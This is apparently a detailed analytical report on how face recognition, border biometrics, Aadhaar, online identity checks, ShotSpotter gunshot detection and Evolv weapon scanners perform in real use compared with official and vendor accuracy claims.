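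The case became public that June. Within days James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, told a public meeting that if his officers relied on the software alone, it would misidentify people about 96% of the time. He was estimating from experience, in defence of the department's rule that officers must investigate further. Such a high error rate is possible even with algorithms that score well in NIST's tests. If the suspect has a usable photograph in the database in only 4% of cases, a flawless algorithm will still put a stranger first in the other 96%. But Michigan also searched driving licence photographs, so most local suspects were probably in the database, and poor probe images are the likelier reason for his high estimate.

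Detroit police made another wrongful arrest after Craig's warning. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. The software had returned an old police photograph of her, and the victim had then picked her picture from a set that officers showed him.

In both cases, a person's choice from a set of photographs seemed to confirm the software's result. When a set is built around the top candidate, the software has chosen that person for looking like the culprit, and officers have chosen the others as fillers. A witness who remembers the culprit fairly well will tend to pick the lookalike, even if the real culprit is absent. The city settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that officers would no longer make arrests on a search result alone, or on a set of photographs that followed directly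 from one.

Police outside Detroit have made similar mistakes. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a Washington Post investigation which found that officers routinely arrested the software's most likely match without first investigating. Guariglia writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants to ban police use of face recognition. The trade press, which has no such aim, described the same failure in Florida in October 2026. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) attributes the wrongful arrests there to officers who treated candidate results as probable cause, the legal grounds American police need for an arrest.

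Nobody knows how often this happens in the United States. The US Commission on Civil Rights (2024) found no comprehensive data on the real-world accuracy of face recognition in federal law enforcement. Katie Kinsey (2024) told the commission in a written statement that nobody had tested police systems under real-world conditions. We know of most errors from court cases and news reports, which leave out anyone police questioned and released without explaining that a computer had suggested the name.

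## How do border and identity checks perform against their specifications?

Border agencies often set written accuracy targets for matching, which police forces seldom do for face searches, so outsiders can compare the results with the targets. Several identity programmes have met their matching targets while failing to check a large share of the people passing through. This was possible because the targets covered only people whose photographs or fingerprints reached the software.

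### Cameras at the boarding gate

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has to record when foreign visitors leave the country. It used to rely on airlines' passenger lists, which can't reveal that someone is travelling on another person's passport, but now also uses face matching at departure gates. Before a flight, CBP's software collects passport, visa and border photographs of everyone on the passenger list. A camera at the gate photographs each passenger, and the software looks for a match in that small gallery. If it finds none, staff compare the passenger with the passport by eye.

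These conditions suit face recognition well. The gallery holds one planeload of people, nearly all of whom are about to walk past the camera, and most of the pictures come from official documents.

*Progress Made, but CBP Faces Challenges Implementing a Biometric Capability* (2018), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives two success rates for a pilot at nine airports in 2017. The technical match rate, which included only passengers who were photographed and had a picture in the gallery, averaged 98% from August to December. The biometric confirmation rate, which included all eligible passengers, averaged 85%.

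In December, the software matched 98.1% of passengers who had both a camera photo and a gallery picture, but cameras photographed only about 85% of passengers and the gallery held pictures of about 99%. Multiplying the three rates gives 82.6%, close to the 82.7% confirmation rate CBP reported for the month. The same calculation for September gives 93%, against a reported 86.5%, so either one of that month's inputs is wrong or something else was preventing confirmations.

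Most of the photographs were missing for operational reasons unrelated to face recognition. The cameras depended on airport wireless networks, which slowed when terminals were full. At Dulles airport near Washington, the auditors watched staff reboot one camera five times during a single boarding, while more than 40 passengers got on the plane unchecked. In Atlanta, an airline stopped using the camera early to avoid a delay, and about 120 people boarded without a match. CBP officers had other duties that took priority, and in December they could not process 18 flights at all.

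The matching itself failed more often for young and old passengers and for US citizens. People under 29 were 18% of travellers but 36% of failed matches, and people over 70 were 4% of travellers but 10% of failures. Matches failed about three times as often for the younger group as for travellers between these ages, and about three and a half times as often for the older group. CBP partly blamed old photographs. Matches were up to six times as likely to fail for US citizens as for foreigners, largely because the government held fewer pictures of US citizens. The pilot's figures also excluded everyone under 14 or over 79, the ages at which one would expect the most matching problems.

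The auditors confirmed the 98% figure by recalculating it from CBP's data. But CBP had set no target rates for the pilot to compare it with, and its staff had adjusted the algorithm as results came in to reduce failed matches.

### The 2019 test

CBP did write requirements for the full system, and an independent test team within the agency measured the system against them in May and June 2019. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published the results in *Facial Recognition* (2020). The table also includes the 2017 pilot and the figures that Homeland Security gave in 2025.

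| | Requirement | 2017 pilot | 2019 test | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed travellers matched to the right person | at least 90% | 98% | 98% | at least 98% |
| Travellers matched to the wrong person | at most 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.0092% | 0.02% |
| Eligible travellers photographed | at least 97% | about 85% (December) | about 80% | requirement dropped in 2022 |

The system comfortably met both matching requirements. Its wrong-match rate was about one in 11,000, less than a tenth of the limit. But it photographed only about 80% of the travellers it was supposed to, so it confirmed the identity of about 78%, and even a flawless algorithm would have confirmed only about 80%.

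The requirements were also too low for the programme's purpose. According to DHS OIG, CBP eventually wanted to confirm 97% to 100% of foreign visitors' departures at major airports. A system that photographed 97% of travellers and matched 90% of the photographs would have met both requirements but confirmed only 87% of departures. Even at the 98% match rate that CBP achieved, photographing the required 97% of travellers would have confirmed only 95%.

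Camera faults and wrongly configured gates caused some of the shortfall. Airline staff caused the rest by sending families and wheelchair users around the camera to speed up boarding. The 98% figure leaves out these passengers, and nobody knows how well the system would have matched them. Small children and wheelchair users, who sit below the camera's usual height, are probably harder to match than average.

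The 0.0092% is also weak evidence of how often an impostor would get through. It is the share of travellers whom the system matched to somebody else, and nearly all the travellers tested were honest passengers whose own picture was in the gallery and would normally score highest. An impostor would choose a passport whose photograph looked like him.

GAO staff watched passengers board five flights. On one, the software failed to match about a quarter of the passengers, even after repeated attempts, because the cameras and lighting at the gate produced poor pictures. CBP learned of the problem from GAO, then found it on other flights from that terminal.

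CBP's monitoring was likely to miss such problems. It reviewed two randomly chosen flights per airport per week, so a fault at a gate that handled one in 20 of an airport's flights had about a 10% chance of appearing in a given week's sample. CBP officials said they considered closer monitoring unnecessary because match rates for captured photographs were consistently high, but those rates excluded travelers whose photographs were not captured. CBP has since introduced automatic performance reports, and GAO accepted that they solve the problem.

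Homeland Security's own test director had doubts about the photographs, and he also wrote that the gate cameras gave CBP officers at airports no clear, measurable benefit. He normally rated programmes as effective, effective with limitations or not effective, and this finding would usually have led to the lowest rating. But the cameras did make departure records more reliable, so he created a new category, "potential to be operationally effective". The department approved full deployment in December 2019.

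### How the photo requirement disappeared

The test team had recommended standards for the airlines' cameras so they could photograph people of all heights. CBP declined, saying it didn't want to tell airlines what equipment to buy. GAO then recommended a plan for meeting the 97% requirement. CBP agreed, but by June 2021 it had removed the requirement from its draft specification, and the department approved the new version in November 2022. GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented.

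CBP wrote the requirement when it thought it might own and run the cameras. By July 2022, GAO reported, officials were pointing out that airlines took part voluntarily and that CBP did not have the staff to watch every gate. CBP couldn't sensibly hold itself to a target that airlines were free to ignore, but dropping it left the same travellers unchecked and removed the only one of the three requirements that the system had failed.

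The most recent official figures are in a rule published in the Federal Register (2025). CBP estimates from its own analysis that it correctly matches at least 98% of travellers and wrongly matches 0.02%. The wrong-match rate is about double the 2019 result, but it covers arrivals as well as departures and is still a fifth of the limit.

The rule says that the system must correctly match at least 97% "of all in-scope travelers", while GAO gives the minimum as 90%. Both numbers may be genuine, with 90% as the minimum and 97% as the goal, since the inspector general had described 97% as the objective for the finished system. If the 97% applied to all eligible travellers, the 2019 system missed it by 19 percentage points. CBP can meet it only by leaving out travellers who were not photographed. The rule quotes a warning from NIST that a simple miss rate ignores failures to capture a photograph.

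A 2021 CBP study found that about 0.28% of departing travellers opted out, too few to explain the gap. According to the rule, airline staff may still choose to board people without a photograph, and CBP has not yet reached its planned 97% rollout at departure gates. On arrival, CBP's own officers run the checks, and the agency finished installing face matching at airports nationwide by the end of 2022. Arrivals and departures use the same matching service, so the difference comes from who runs the checks.

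CBP also says that its operational data show no measurable differences between demographic groups. It doesn't record race, so it uses citizenship as a proxy, along with age and sex. This method can't detect a difference between Black and white Americans, because they share a citizenship. The rule also removes the age exemptions, so CBP may now photograph children under 14 and people over 79 when they leave the country. The older match rates don't include these age groups.

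*DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit* (Edwards, 2026) describes a spring 2026 trial on people leaving the United States on foot, over a bridge between Texas and Mexico. Homeland Security invited six companies to its Maryland test site, chose three systems, two of them from NEC, and built a replica of the crossing for the companies to practise in. It then filmed real pedestrians by day and after dark, some in hats and sunglasses. The only result officials gave was that image capture "exceeded expectations", and they did not say what they had expected.

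### Passport checks in a test hall

Homeland Security published a wider set of results in January 2025. HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS's Use of Facial Recognition* lists eight uses, including departure gates, arrivals and airport security, and says that the department tested the most significant ones at its Maryland facility. The main result was that fully operational systems worked more than 99% of the time on average.

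One of the eight is the identity check at airport security, a 1:1 check in which software compares a traveller's ID with a photo taken on the spot. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that more than 1,600 volunteers took part in the tests. The system matched over 99% of white volunteers and 98% of Black volunteers, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The gap between people with lighter and darker skin was similar in the tests of CBP's systems.

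The failure rate for Black volunteers was at least twice the rate for white volunteers, a gap of one percentage point. At those rates, a million Black travellers would need about 20,000 manual checks, and a million white travellers would need fewer than 10,000. The tests weren't designed to settle whether a gap this small is real. According to ExecutiveGov's *Report Details Accuracy, Reliability of DHS Facial Recognition Tech*, they could reliably detect differences of five points or more, and no group's match rate was below 97%.

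The weakest result again came from taking the picture. In a prototype for a fast security lane, the software that checks for a face before photographing it succeeded between 88% and 97% of the time, and did worse with darker-skinned volunteers. The 99% average excludes this result because it covers only operational systems. The department responded by letting staff take the photograph manually, which is cheap and probably effective when staff are present.

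### The European Union's Entry/Exit System

The EU also has rules on biometric performance. Its Entry/Exit System, which began operating in October 2025, replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors from outside the EU with a record of their fingerprints and face. The law that created the system requires the European Commission to set requirements for false positive identifications, false negative identifications and failures to enrol. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329 contains the detailed specifications for using fingerprints and faces to verify a claimed identity and to search the whole database.

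Including failures to enrol improves on CBP's current specification because it counts visitors whose fingerprints the scanner can't read against the system, though it still leaves out visitors whom border guards wave through without a scan.

That second group was large at first because countries had to register only 10% of eligible travellers at the start and 35% after three months. They could also leave out fingerprints and photographs for the first 60 days. They had to use the system fully by 10 April 2026. In December 2025, with most travellers still unregistered, the airports' association ACI Europe said that border checks were taking up to 70% longer. The rules also let countries partly suspend the system for limited periods after April if queues grew too long. European border guards therefore have the same reason as American gate staff to skip the biometric step, and they are most likely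 to do so at the busiest times.

The Commission has announced how many crossings the system recorded and how many people guards turned away. No error rates measured in live operation are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the system meets its accuracy specifications.

### Aadhaar

India's Aadhaar programme has given more than a billion people an identity number linked to their fingerprints, irises and face. At enrolment, the software searches the whole database to check that the applicant doesn't already have a number. Later, when someone collects subsidised food or opens a bank account, a scanner compares a fingerprint or iris with the one record for the claimed number.

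Aadhaar's impressive accuracy figures are for enrolment. In 2012 the Unique Identification Authority of India, which runs Aadhaar, reported on tests with 84 million people in the database. The software missed 11 of about 31,400 known duplicates (0.035%) and wrongly flagged 0.057% of new applicants as duplicates.

Both rates were likely to change as the programme grew. If the software compares each applicant with every record separately, it would wrongly flag about 0.8% of applicants for staff to check by hand once 1.2 billion people were enrolled.

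The 0.035% miss rate from the test is harder to reconcile with field results. India's Comptroller and Auditor General found in its report 24 of 2021 that the Aadhaar authority had cancelled more than 475,000 numbers as duplicates by November 2019. At the test's miss rate, people would have had to attempt about 1.36 billion duplicate enrolments for the software to miss that many, which is more than all the Aadhaar numbers issued by then. Either the software missed far more than in the test, or many duplicates arose in ways the test did not cover, such as operators attaching the wrong person's fingerprints to an application.

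Everyday authentication fails much more often. In March 2018 the authority's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, told India's Supreme Court that national failure rates were 6% for fingerprints and 8.54% for irises. For government services the success rate was 88%. The 2012 figures measured a different task, with trained operators and all ten fingers, so the two sets don't conflict. The 2018 figures are the relevant ones for someone in a ration shop with worn fingertips and a poor mobile signal.

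A failed scan doesn't always mean a lost ration, since people can try again or use another method. The *State of Aadhaar* report for 2017–18, based on household surveys by the research organisation IDinsight, found that Aadhaar-related problems kept 0.8% of food-ration beneficiaries from their entitlements in the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and West Bengal, and 2.2% in Rajasthan. Those rates are far below 12%, but they apply to programmes with tens of millions of beneficiaries, many of them very poor.

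The best evidence on the check's effects is a randomised experiment in the state of Jharkhand by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar. Requiring a fingerprint did not, by itself, reduce the amount of grain that went missing. It cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration account. Measures of matching accuracy would not include that loss, because these people had no record to match.

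The auditor also found that the companies supplying the matching software had fallen short of the agreed service levels, and recommended that the authority penalise them for deficient performance in both duplicate searches and authentication. It found that the authority had no system for analysing why authentications failed, and that residents themselves had requested and paid for about 73% of the biometric updates in 2018–19 to replace faulty biometrics captured at enrolment.

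### Proving identity online

Public agencies increasingly let people prove who they are from home, usually by photographing an identity document and taking a selfie. Software then checks whether the document is genuine, whether the selfie shows a live person and whether the faces match. An error in any of these checks can block a legitimate applicant.

The US General Services Administration, which buys services for the federal government, tested five commercial products with 3,991 volunteers. Kaniz Fatima, Stephanie Schuckers and colleagues published the results in 2024. One of the better products rejected 10.5% of genuine users, plus or minus 4.5 points, and its rate for every demographic group fell within that margin. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. A third did better with Asian American and Pacific Islander participants than with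 everyone else.

The researchers' definition of fairness was loose. A product passed if every group's rejection rate fell within the margin, so it could reject 7% of one group and 14% of another and still pass. A wide margin is hard to avoid when the sample has to be divided by age, sex, race and skin tone. As in the National Physical Laboratory's verdict on the Essex software, "equitable" here allows for some difference between groups.

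The overall rejection rate of 10.5% is about ten times the limit in NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines, under which face comparison software should wrongly reject no more than one genuine person in 100. The comparison is slightly unfair because the guideline covers only the face match, while the study measured the whole process, including bad photographs of driving licences. A failure at any stage can still stop an applicant from claiming a benefit.

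Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate has tested the stages separately, in three phases covering document checks, face matching and the detection of fakes such as masks and replayed video. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* calls this the most detailed benchmark available. The directorate did not name the companies behind the results, so a buyer can learn how widely products differ but has to ask each bidder which anonymous entry was theirs.

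Government suppliers can also misstate what they sell. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs Login.gov, a sign-in service for other federal agencies. In 2023, its inspector general found that GSA had told those agencies the service met a NIST identity-proofing standard that required a biometric or in-person check, although Login.gov did neither. The agencies relied on GSA's claim, and GSA billed them more than $10 million, including for services that were supposed to meet the standard.

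### Face matching on officers' phones

Since 2025, US immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search for their faces. The technology news site 404 Media, which revealed the app in June 2025, reported that the app searches about 200 million photographs. Homeland Security lists NEC as the supplier in its public list of AI systems.

The app differs from the gate cameras in almost every respect that affects accuracy. At the gate, a departing passenger faces a fixed camera, and the system searches a gallery of a few hundred expected people. With the app, an officer holds a phone up to someone who may be frightened, moving or looking away. The app then searches several hundred thousand times as many pictures, and the person may not be in any of them.

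According to court testimony reported by 404 Media in January 2026, officers in Oregon photographed a detained woman twice, and their face recognition app returned two different names, both wrong. One case can't establish an error rate, but this one is consistent with a search that returns the nearest lookalike each time.

Some officials have treated the results as much more certain than that. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said immigration officials told his staff that they regarded a match as a definitive determination of someone's status and that officers could put it ahead of a birth certificate.

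If a good algorithm had a false match rate of one in five billion, the rate NIST derived for searches of 12 million people, it would wrongly return someone in roughly 4% of searches of 200 million photographs for people who aren't in the database. In January 2026 Illinois and Chicago said in a lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times. If half of those searches were for people with no photograph in the database, about 2,000 would have returned someone else's name, even if every picture had been as clear as a police mugshot.

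## Are gunshot detectors as accurate as their makers say?

More than 170 police departments use ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detector. Its maker, the Californian company SoundThinking, advertises an accuracy of 97%, but auditors in several cities have found evidence of a shooting at only about one alert in ten. Neither figure measures how often the system is right. Alerts are hard to check because, by the time officers arrive, the sound is over and anyone who fired has usually left.

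### From a bang to an alert

ShotSpotter consists of microphones spread around a neighbourhood, software that picks out sudden loud sounds, and employees who listen to the recordings. The company that makes it was also called ShotSpotter until recently. New York has more than 2,000 of these sensors.

The software locates a sound mainly by comparing when it reached each sensor. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if one sensor records a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 metres closer to the first. That places the source on a curve between the two. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the source is where the curves cross. The system also uses the angle at which the sound arrives, as the Chicago Office of Inspector General explains in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). A timing error of 0.07 seconds corresponds to about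 25 metres, which is the company's allowed margin of error.

An algorithm then judges whether the sound resembles gunfire. An employee listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and either alerts the police or dismisses the sound, normally within 60 seconds. Employees dismiss most of the sounds. The accuracy figures therefore measure the software and the human listeners together. The listeners' hardest job is telling gunshots from fireworks.

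### Where the 97% comes from

The ShotSpotter website claimed 97% accuracy across all customers over two years, including a false positive rate of 0.5%. Here "false positive rate" means the share of alerts that were wrong, not the false positive identification rate (FPIR), so the company was claiming 99.5% precision.

The company commissioned a consultancy to check the claim. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) covers about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021. Its data on errors start with the police. When a force thinks the system has made a mistake, it tells the company, whose staff investigate and decide whether there was one. They count four kinds of error:

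- an alert when there was no gunfire
- gunfire that the system recorded but the company dismissed
- gunfire that the sensors missed
- an alert more than 25 metres from the true location

Edgeworth recalculated the rates from these decisions and confirmed an accuracy of 97.69%, with false alerts making up 0.36% of the total.

An alert counts as accurate unless police report an error to the company, even if officers searched the area and found nothing. If a police force never reported an error, the system would score 100%.

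Suppose a system sends 1,000 alerts in a year, half for real gunfire and half for fireworks, and misses another 100 shootings. Officers find nothing at most of the addresses, but they report only five alerts as false, and they learn of only 18 of the missed shootings. The score below is the number of correct alerts divided by the total number of alerts and missed shootings.

| | What happened | What police reported |
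|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False alerts | 500 | 5 |
| Missed shootings | 100 | 18 |
| Score | 500 of 1,100 (45%) | 995 of 1,018 (98%) |

In the reported column, a system whose alerts are wrong half the time has a false positive rate of 0.5% and an accuracy of nearly 98%, close to the advertised figures. ShotSpotter's score would be much the same if half its alerts were wrong, though the example doesn't show that they are.

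To test whether uneven reporting mattered, Edgeworth removed the tenth of customers that reported the fewest errors, and accuracy for 2019 fell from 97.39% to 96.65%. Because the change was under one percentage point, Edgeworth concluded that customers' reporting habits made little difference. But removing these customers lowered accuracy in all three years, and in 2019 the error rate rose by more than a quarter, from 2.6% to 3.4%. The bigger weakness is that the test compares customers only with each other, so if almost every police force rarely reports false alerts, accuracy will still be overstated after the worst tenth are removed.

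### New York's guarantee

New York's police department added a performance standard to its contract when it renewed in 2021. The system must detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covers and locate it within 25 metres. Guns with silencers and small-calibre rounds don't count. If the company falls short in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owes a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees, or about 15% of the quarter's. The formula appears in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024:

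performance = alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + wrongly dismissed shootings)

The formula counts false alerts the same way as real ones, in both the numerator and the denominator, so each false alert raises the score. In Manhattan in July 2022, the company sent 95 alerts, missed seven shootings and wrongly dismissed 11, which gave a score of 84%. If it had also sent 67 alerts for firecrackers, it would have scored 90% and met the target.

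The formula also counts every alert as a success without confirmation, but counts a miss only if police confirm the shooting. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 missed or wrongly dismissed shootings, a score of 88%. A fairer comparison would count only confirmed shootings on both sides. Across the city, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts in the months the auditors sampled. If the same was true in Manhattan, the system detected about 120 to 300 confirmed shootings there and missed 213, a detection rate of 36% to 59%.

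The company missed the target in Manhattan in 30 of the 41 months to December 2022, even by the contract's generous measure. It blamed noise, building density and the type of construction in Harlem, and it moved or replaced some sensors. In the first half of 2023, the score was above 90% in every borough.

But the company's score can rise without any improvement in detection, because police learn of many misses from 911 calls, and residents may call less if they expect the microphones to report gunfire for them. *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (Heisler, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), an audit by Pittsburgh's city controller, reports that 911 calls about gunfire fell by about half between 2017 and 2024. A brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026) gives a fall of 42.1% in Detroit, which it attributes to people reporting less gunfire, though calls there rose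 again the following year.

SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a rebuttal to a police reform group, calls it "absolutely false" that the company has no contractual liability for false alerts. The company may be right about other cities' contracts, but the formula in New York's contract imposes no penalty for false alerts.

### What officers found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts that police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime at 4,556 of them, which is 9.1% of all the alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The true share may be slightly lower, because the records didn't show the weapon used in homicides and the inspector general counted every homicide as a gun crime. For about 70% of the alerts with an outcome, officers used a catch-all code for miscellaneous police work.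 They documented stopping people after 1,056 alerts and recovered at least one gun after 152 of these.

The New York auditors found similar rates. Police confirmed 20% of alerts as shootings in July 2022, 17% in September 2022 and between 8% and 13% in each of the first six months of 2023. In June 2023, the month the auditors studied most closely, officers confirmed 122 of 940 alerts (13%). They rejected 47 (5%) as unfounded, in some cases because of firecrackers, and could not determine whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings. Investigating the 818 alerts they did not confirm took about 427 hours, or twice that if officers went in pairs.

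The 47 unfounded alerts count against the company's claim, because officers decided in these cases that there had been no shooting. Their share, 5%, is about 14 times the 0.36% that Edgeworth calculated. June comes just before Independence Day, so fireworks may have made it an unusually bad month. Still, at a rate of 5%, the 672,000 alerts in Edgeworth's study would have included about 34,000 false ones, compared with about 2,400 at Edgeworth's rate. Police forces probably don't report most of the false alerts they recognise, let alone those they can't identify.

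In Pittsburgh, officers classed 25% of ShotSpotter alerts as unfounded, while another 16% led to a written report and under 1% to an arrest. The figures for 911 calls about gunfire were almost identical, at 24%, 14% and under 1%. In their audit, Heisler and colleagues concluded that alerts were just as productive as calls, counting 63% of alerts and 61% of calls as productive. SoundThinking's *Gunshot Detection Technology*, a page of rebuttals, lists the audit among the independent studies that the company says confirm ShotSpotter's value.

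The auditors' definition of "productive" included cases that officers closed as needing no report, which made up 45% of all alerts. Officers who search a street and find nothing might well close the case that way, so the 63% figure is weak evidence of accuracy. The comparison with 911 calls is more useful. It suggests that police are no less likely to find something after a detector alert than after a 911 call, but that alerts send them out far more often. Pittsburgh had more than 3,000 alerts in 2021, while 911 callers reported gunfire 780 times in 2024.

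### The company's replies

SoundThinking (2024) answered the New York audit in a letter to Brad Lander, then the city's comptroller. The company mainly argued that a missing shell casing doesn't mean nobody fired. Revolvers don't eject casings, people who shoot from cars may drive off with theirs, and other shooters pick them up because police can trace them. Victims leave the scene, witnesses refuse to talk and cameras don't cover every street. The company attached recordings of alerts that police had not confirmed and said that anyone could tell they were gunshots.

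The company's recordings show that some unconfirmed alerts were real. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, Lander said that false positives sent officers to backfiring cars and other loud noises "nearly 87 percent of the time". That figure counts every unconfirmed alert as false, which the audit did not establish. But the company chose the recordings itself, so they can't show how many of the other unconfirmed alerts were real.

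The argument also undermines the company's own figure. If an empty street doesn't prove that an alert was false, it doesn't prove that the alert was right either, yet the 97% counts the alert as right unless someone complains. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, found that 86% of police responses to alerts in Chicago led to no criminal case report. Edgeworth Economics, the consulting firm that checked the 97%, responded in its *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago* that measuring accuracy by the lack of a police report is "baseless and misleading", but a lack of complaints is no better as a measure.

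In the letter, SoundThinking also accuses the auditors of replacing the police department's measure with their own, but the auditors took their counts from the department's tracking report. The accusation is inconsistent with a later passage, where the company calls the department's standard for confirming a shooting "misguided".

The company also says that 75% to 80% of shootings in New York go unreported to 911, so the lack of a call is weak evidence that an alert was false. In the June 2023 data, someone called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings. If only 20% to 25% of real gunfire leads to a call, those 89 imply roughly 360 to 450 real shootings among the 940 alerts, so only 38% to 47% of the alerts were correct. This estimate assumes that the unconfirmed alerts had no 911 calls reporting a shooting, because the audit counted such a call as enough to confirm an alert. If officers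 did not apply that rule strictly, the share of correct alerts would be higher.

Estimates of unreported gunfire can also depend on the system they are meant to justify. Edgeworth cites research published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which found that 88% of shootings in the city went unreported. The researchers used ShotSpotter alerts to count the shootings, so any false alert would look like a shooting that nobody reported.

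### Response times

SoundThinking's broader complaint is that the audit should have measured whether police learn of gunfire in real time and arrive quickly enough to save lives. The sensors do seem to give police information they wouldn't otherwise have. In June 2023, nobody called 911 about 33 of the shootings that New York police confirmed after an alert.

Police respond faster to ShotSpotter alerts than to 911 calls, but the difference is smaller than advertised. Public data had suggested that officers reached alerts five minutes sooner, but those data compared the alerts with all critical calls, including burglaries and robberies. The auditors compared them with calls about outdoor gunfire and found average response times of 3 minutes 50 seconds for alerts and 5 minutes 28 seconds for calls, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds.

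The police objected that the auditors' comparison leaves out the time a caller takes to pick up the phone. That is a fair point, but the comparison also leaves out the 43 seconds, on average, between a gunshot and its ShotSpotter alert. With ShotSpotter, officers took 4 minutes 33 seconds to respond, counting from the shot. ShotSpotter's advantage would be larger than the auditors calculated only if people waited more than 43 seconds to call, and it would reach five minutes only if they waited about four minutes.

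SoundThinking says a proper comparison is impossible because most shootings produce no call. But the police could compare the alert and call times for the 89 confirmed shootings that produced both.

Pittsburgh's auditors found that ShotSpotter was about 63% faster, compared with 30% in New York. The Pittsburgh figure covers only the time it took to get officers on the road, which is where an automatic alert helps most. It leaves out the drive, which takes just as long with or without an alert.

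Faster responses have not clearly reduced violence. Confirmed gunshot injuries in Pittsburgh averaged about 200 a year both before and after the city expanded the system. A study of 68 large metropolitan counties, which the Chicago inspector general cites, found no significant effect on gun homicides. SoundThinking calls reducing gun violence the "wrong expectation" for its product. Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in 2024, and in 2025 homicides fell by about 32% in the neighbourhoods that once had sensors and by 29% citywide, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Many other things affect homicide rates, so this doesn't prove the system was useless, but there is no sign that removing it led to more deaths.

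### How a field test could narrow the range

In June 2023, between 5% and 87% of New York's alerts were false. The share was 5% if every unconfirmed alert was real gunfire and 87% if none was, assuming officers classified the other alerts correctly.

The share of alerts that were correct depends on how often officers find evidence at real shootings. If they find it half the time, the 13% of alerts they confirmed would mean that about 26% were correct. If they find it a quarter of the time, about 52% were correct. For more than 90% to be correct, officers would have to find no evidence at about six in seven real shootings, even though an alert brings them close to the spot within minutes. None of the three city audits measured how often officers find evidence at real shootings.

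A controlled test avoids the problem because the testers know what made each sound and where. They can fire guns safely at set times and places, without warning the company's reviewers, and measure how many shots the system detects and how accurately it locates them. They can also set off firecrackers in the same streets and count how many produce alerts. The law journal article *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) argues that the company has largely ignored this kind of validation and error-rate testing, and that its accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis. SoundThinking says it has published validation results.

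Live-fire tests would measure how many shots the detectors miss, but not their precision, the share of alerts caused by gunfire. Precision depends on how much gunfire a neighbourhood has compared with fireworks, construction noise and backfiring engines. To measure it, a city would need to investigate a random sample of real alerts much more thoroughly than a patrol does. It could choose alerts in places with working police cameras, search each scene again in daylight and ask independent experts to judge the recordings. A sample of 400 alerts whose cause could be established would give the precision to within about five percentage points. The estimate would apply only to streets with cameras, but it would still be far better than a range of 5% to 87%.

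Chicago has the best opportunity to test vendors' claims independently. In October 2026 its chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, announced a trial in six police districts, partly to "independently evaluate vendors' claims", while the city weighed bids from nine firms, including SoundThinking. The trial was due to start within two weeks, but by 18 November it had no start date. Focal News' *Chicago's Public Safety Tech Pilot May Include AI Gun Detection* (2026) reported that it might begin early in 2027 and include software that looks for guns in camera footage. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that the city is changing its plan for the trial.

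On 18 November the city council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay (Lum 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*). If she awards a contract by then, the city will choose its supplier before the trial produces any results.

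## What did trials of weapon scanners, video analysis and crime prediction find?

Some schools already use camera software to look for guns, and Chicago may do the same in its delayed trial. Other public bodies have tried walk-through weapon scanners and software that scans video for signs of trouble or predicts where crime will happen. Most of these bodies counted false alarms, but few counted misses.

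### Evolv's scanners in the New York subway

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner for schools, stadiums and other venues. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields, and its software checks whether the metal a person carries resembles a weapon. An ordinary metal detector reacts to almost any large piece of metal, so visitors have to empty their pockets, a step Evolv offered to remove. According to MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Evolv Technologies Over Alleged False Claims About AI Security Scanners*, the company promoted Express as able to detect all weapons while ignoring binders, laptops and water bottles left in bags.

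The two parts of that promise conflict, because a setting sensitive enough to catch a small knife will also flag more laptops. According to a complaint by the US trade regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), scanners at one school missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student then used it to stab another student. The FTC says the false alarm rate reached 50% after the school raised the sensitivity.

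New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced in March 2024 that the city would try scanners in the subway, and showed reporters one made by Evolv. The company already faced accusations of doctoring software test results (Fortune, 2024). When the 30-day trial began in July, Adams said, "This is good technology", according to ABC News' *New York City turns to AI-powered scanners*.

The police published the results in a four-sentence statement in October. They had made 2,749 scans at 20 stations, with 118 false positives (4.29%), according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. City Limits reports that they found 12 knives and no guns.

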